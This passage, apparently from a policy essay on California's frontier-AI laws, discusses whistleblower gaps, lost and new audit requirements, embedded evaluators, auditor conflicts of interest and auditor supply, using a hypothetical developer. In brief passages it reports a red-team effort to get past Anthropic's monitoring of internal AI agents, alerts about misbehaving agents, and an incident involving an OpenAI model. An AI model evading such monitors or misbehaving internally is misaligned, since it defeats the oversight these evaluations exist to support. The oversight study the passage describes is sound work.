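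Defenders of the final act can reply that the general law still protects other employees. SB 53 expressly preserves their right under section 1102.5 to report violations of the act, and the general law places the same burden of proof on an employer accused of retaliation. Technology trade groups made a similar argument about AB 1405, a bill that included separate protections for the staff of AI auditors. They called those protections unnecessary because existing law was already "robust", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

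This reply is right about the accountant. A materially false safety statement violates SB 53, so the general law protects her if she reports one, even though she has no responsibility for safety. The word "illusion" is therefore too strong in her case.

The reply does not help contractors. The outside testers know whether they tested Lark 4, but Larkfield could stop hiring them if they spoke up, and SB 53's ban on gagging contracts does not cover them. A court might refuse to enforce a secrecy clause that concealed a violation, but a small testing firm may not want to risk its business on that.

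The general law also fails when a danger breaks no law. Suppose a sales engineer learns that a model reliably helps novices make pathogens, and the company's vague framework does not require it to respond. A covered employee could report the danger itself under SB 53, but the sales engineer, who is not covered, would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated some law. An emptier framework leaves fewer violations to report, so the general law is least useful against companies with minimal statements.

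### How often do employees expose fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied reported frauds at large American companies and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played important roles in detecting them. Investors, auditors and the SEC were not the main sources of detection. Money helped explain why employees came forward, but SB 53 offers no reward.

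That study could include only frauds that somebody exposed, and most of those frauds involved money, which leaves more records than a safety judgement does. The California Report by Bommasani and colleagues was more cautious. It said that whistleblower protections "can" play "a critical role in surfacing misconduct", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

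Employees and regulators can help each other, as they did in the Volkswagen case. California's regulator refused to certify the company's new diesels, which gave an employee a reason to talk, and he explained what the regulator's tests had found.

The first evidence about SB 53 itself should come from the Attorney General, who must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because employees might have had nothing to report, been afraid, or not known about the law. The Attorney General's required report also leaves out employees who are not covered, such as the accountant.

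### The audit that SB 53 lost

An independent auditor can check a developer's conduct without waiting for an employee to raise a concern. A requirement that the legislature deleted from SB 53 would have had an independent auditor check each year from 2030 whether a large developer had followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary, and the Attorney General would have received the results, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Sending the results to the Attorney General would have mattered most for a fictitious statement, because the official who can sue would have learned of it automatically.

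SB 53 was one of several California bills to lose an audit requirement. The legislature also dropped one from a companion chatbot bill before passing it in 2025, and Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on children's chatbots, an earlier version of which had required audits. The committee concluded in July 2026 that the main obstacle was a lack of rules about who could audit AI and what standards they should apply, not a lack of interest.

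### What California has enacted and what it is considering

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that begin to provide those rules. Under SB 813, the state will set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably qualify.

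The two laws suggest different jobs for outside reviewers. A registered auditor checks whether a company has the controls that the law requires. An independent verification organisation reviews a model or system for safety risks and recommends ways to address them, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire either one.

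Newsom signed that executive order later in September, directing state agencies to speed up work on both laws and convening experts to recommend further changes. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its main proposals. Under these proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

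State standards would do more than audits to prevent minimal statements. If the state defined "significant" and specified the safeguards required, Larkfield could no longer satisfy the law with "enhanced safeguards if that ability is significant." Independent testing would mainly help against fictitious statements.

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would turn many of these ideas into law. Her office describes its main provisions in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The bill would strengthen whistleblower protections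 and let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to disclose information about a critical safety incident. It would also require incidents like the attack on Hugging Face to be reported within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to safety statements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | In force since 1 January 2026 | Protect covered employees who report a violation or a serious danger |
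| SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Sets criteria for organisations that can review models |
| AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registry due by 1 January 2029 | Sets rules for AI auditors |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations | Would add state safety standards and mandatory independent testing |
| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Bill introduced 7 December 2026 | Would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers |

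*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and his department co-sponsor the bill, and that several OpenAI employees welcomed it. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. But the bill may change a great deal. SB 53 lost its audit duty late in the legislative process, after passing the same Assembly committee 10–0.

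Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) points out that the federal discussion draft could conflict with California's proposed testing requirements if Congress passes it. Under the draft's own version of those requirements, large developers would hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can establish many facts about a test without deciding whether the model is safe. The table sorts the claims Larkfield might make about Lark 4.

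| Claim | What the auditor can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| External experts tested the model | Contract, payments, access logs, interviews with the testers | Whether they had the right expertise |
| They tested it for two weeks | Login dates and hours worked | Whether two weeks was enough |
| They tested Lark 4 | Which version they used and how Larkfield changed it afterwards | Whether the changes made the result out of date |
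| They found no significant ability | The testers' report, the scores and any unreported runs | Whether the scores were "significant" |
| The safety committee approved the release | Dated minutes and what the members had read | Whether they made a wise decision |

The auditor can check the version with a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights virtually always changes the hash. If the tested file and the released file have the same hash, they are the same model. If the hashes differ, the auditor has to examine what Larkfield did to the model between testing and release. Companies often compress a model before release, for example, which changes the hash but may barely affect what the model can do.

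An auditor should also look for tests the company did not mention. Running a large test uses a lot of computing power, so the company's usage records may show three runs when the system card reports one. To check a reported score, the auditor can ask the company to repeat part of the test on the saved version of the model while the auditor watches.

Checking every claim would be slow, but checking a random selection can work well. Suppose a system card contains 60 checkable claims and the company invented three of them. If each claim is equally likely to be chosen, an auditor who checks 20 has about a 71% chance of picking at least one of the three. Checking ten gives a 43% chance. The company cannot predict which claims the auditor will choose, so any claim it invents might be checked.

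In California, as in Illinois, a compliance audit could not fix an empty framework. The June 2026 version of SB 813 tried to address this with two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would have shown whether a system complied with the law, and an advanced standard would have covered matters of judgement, such as whether the system's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose. Only the advanced standard could have exposed a developer that perfectly followed a very weak framework.

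### Working inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models through a remote connection before release. These tests can show what a model does, but not whether staff review alerts about misbehaving internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, including internal systems, documents and interviews with staff. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat-packing plants.

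METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Before the test, Anthropic could have wrongly called its monitoring effective in good faith, so an evaluator can reveal honest mistakes as well as lies.

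The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even evaluators who work on site can miss a false statement if the company chooses which records they see.

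Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever comparable employees can see, and that companies explain any request they refuse. They also want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A permanent evaluator could have determined how well OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex, a central question in the dispute over that model.

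The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to do so on an ongoing basis. These promises are voluntary, as safety frameworks were before SB 53, so a company can set the terms, choose the evaluators and end the arrangement. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators.

### Secrecy

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator with an employee's access may see unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses, and could later work for a competitor. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting evaluators, restricting what they take off site, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. Inspecting sensitive material on site may also be safer than sending copies to an outside laboratory.

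Companies may also fear that an evaluator will find evidence for a lawsuit. The chance of finding such evidence is a reason for the public to want evaluators, but staff may write less down and speak less openly if they think every doubt will reach a regulator. A good auditor would have to distinguish an ordinary disagreement between engineers from a warning that executives ignored.

Confidentiality rules can also stop an auditor from reporting a lie. Under the April 2025 draft of AB 1405, an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information only with the client's written permission or in listed circumstances, such as responding to a subpoena or an official inquiry. An auditor who discovered that nobody had tested Lark 4 might have had to wait for the Attorney General to ask. A rule requiring auditors to send serious findings to the state would close this gap.

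Public reports need a similar rule. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive details, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected the conclusions. Anthropic's proposal for federal law, which the Assembly committee quoted, would also let evaluators criticise the developer's conduct during the review.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

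An auditor who depends on a company for future fees has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select. It proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and provide funding.

The April 2025 draft of AB 1405 dealt with the most obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor could not have any financial interest in the client apart from the fee, could not work for the client within a year of the audit, and could not audit a company that had employed them in the previous year. The draft also banned auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything material and required them to keep their records for ten years. But the company could still choose the auditor and pay the fee, so a strict auditor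 might lose work to a lenient one.

It would be better if developers paid into a common fund and the state assigned the auditors. Anthropic has also suggested government or pooled funding. Larkfield would then pay the same whether or not the auditor approved its system card, and it could not switch to a more lenient auditor the following year. But the state would have to choose well, because a company could not replace an incompetent auditor either.

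A poor audit could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Under SB 53's good-faith exception, for example, a developer could cite a superficial audit as evidence that its false statement was reasonable. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have gone further by giving developers of certified models a presumption against liability for harm. An audit should count in a developer's favour only if the auditor saw the relevant evidence and checked the claim in question.

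### Are there enough auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, professional rules and the resources for complex audits. They have a point, since auditors without agreed standards could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

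But frontier AI needs few auditors compared with hiring software or financial accounts. Suppose checking each of SB 53's ten framework topics takes one person three weeks, the length of METR's first assessment. One company would need 30 weeks of work and eight companies 240 weeks, or about five people working full time for a year. This estimate is probably far too low, because METR's tester examined only part of one company's monitoring, but even ten times as much work would need only about 50 people. Finding people with the right skills is harder, because AI companies can pay them more.

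AI auditors are also scarce partly because almost nobody has to hire them, which gives firms little reason to train them. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported AB 1405, expected people to move into the field once there was a market for the work. Illinois will test this when its annual audits begin in 2028. The state could also start with simple checks that do not require a settled science of AI risk, such as whether a test took place and who approved a release.

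Those who prefer lighter regulation object to the rules as well as their timing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A company could then have to pay for several audits of the same controls. States could avoid much of this duplication by accepting each other's audits, since California, New York and Illinois impose such similar duties. The association also recommended impact assessments as a more practical alternative to audits. But a company usually writes its own impact assessment, so Larkfield could repeat its claim about two weeks of outside testing there.
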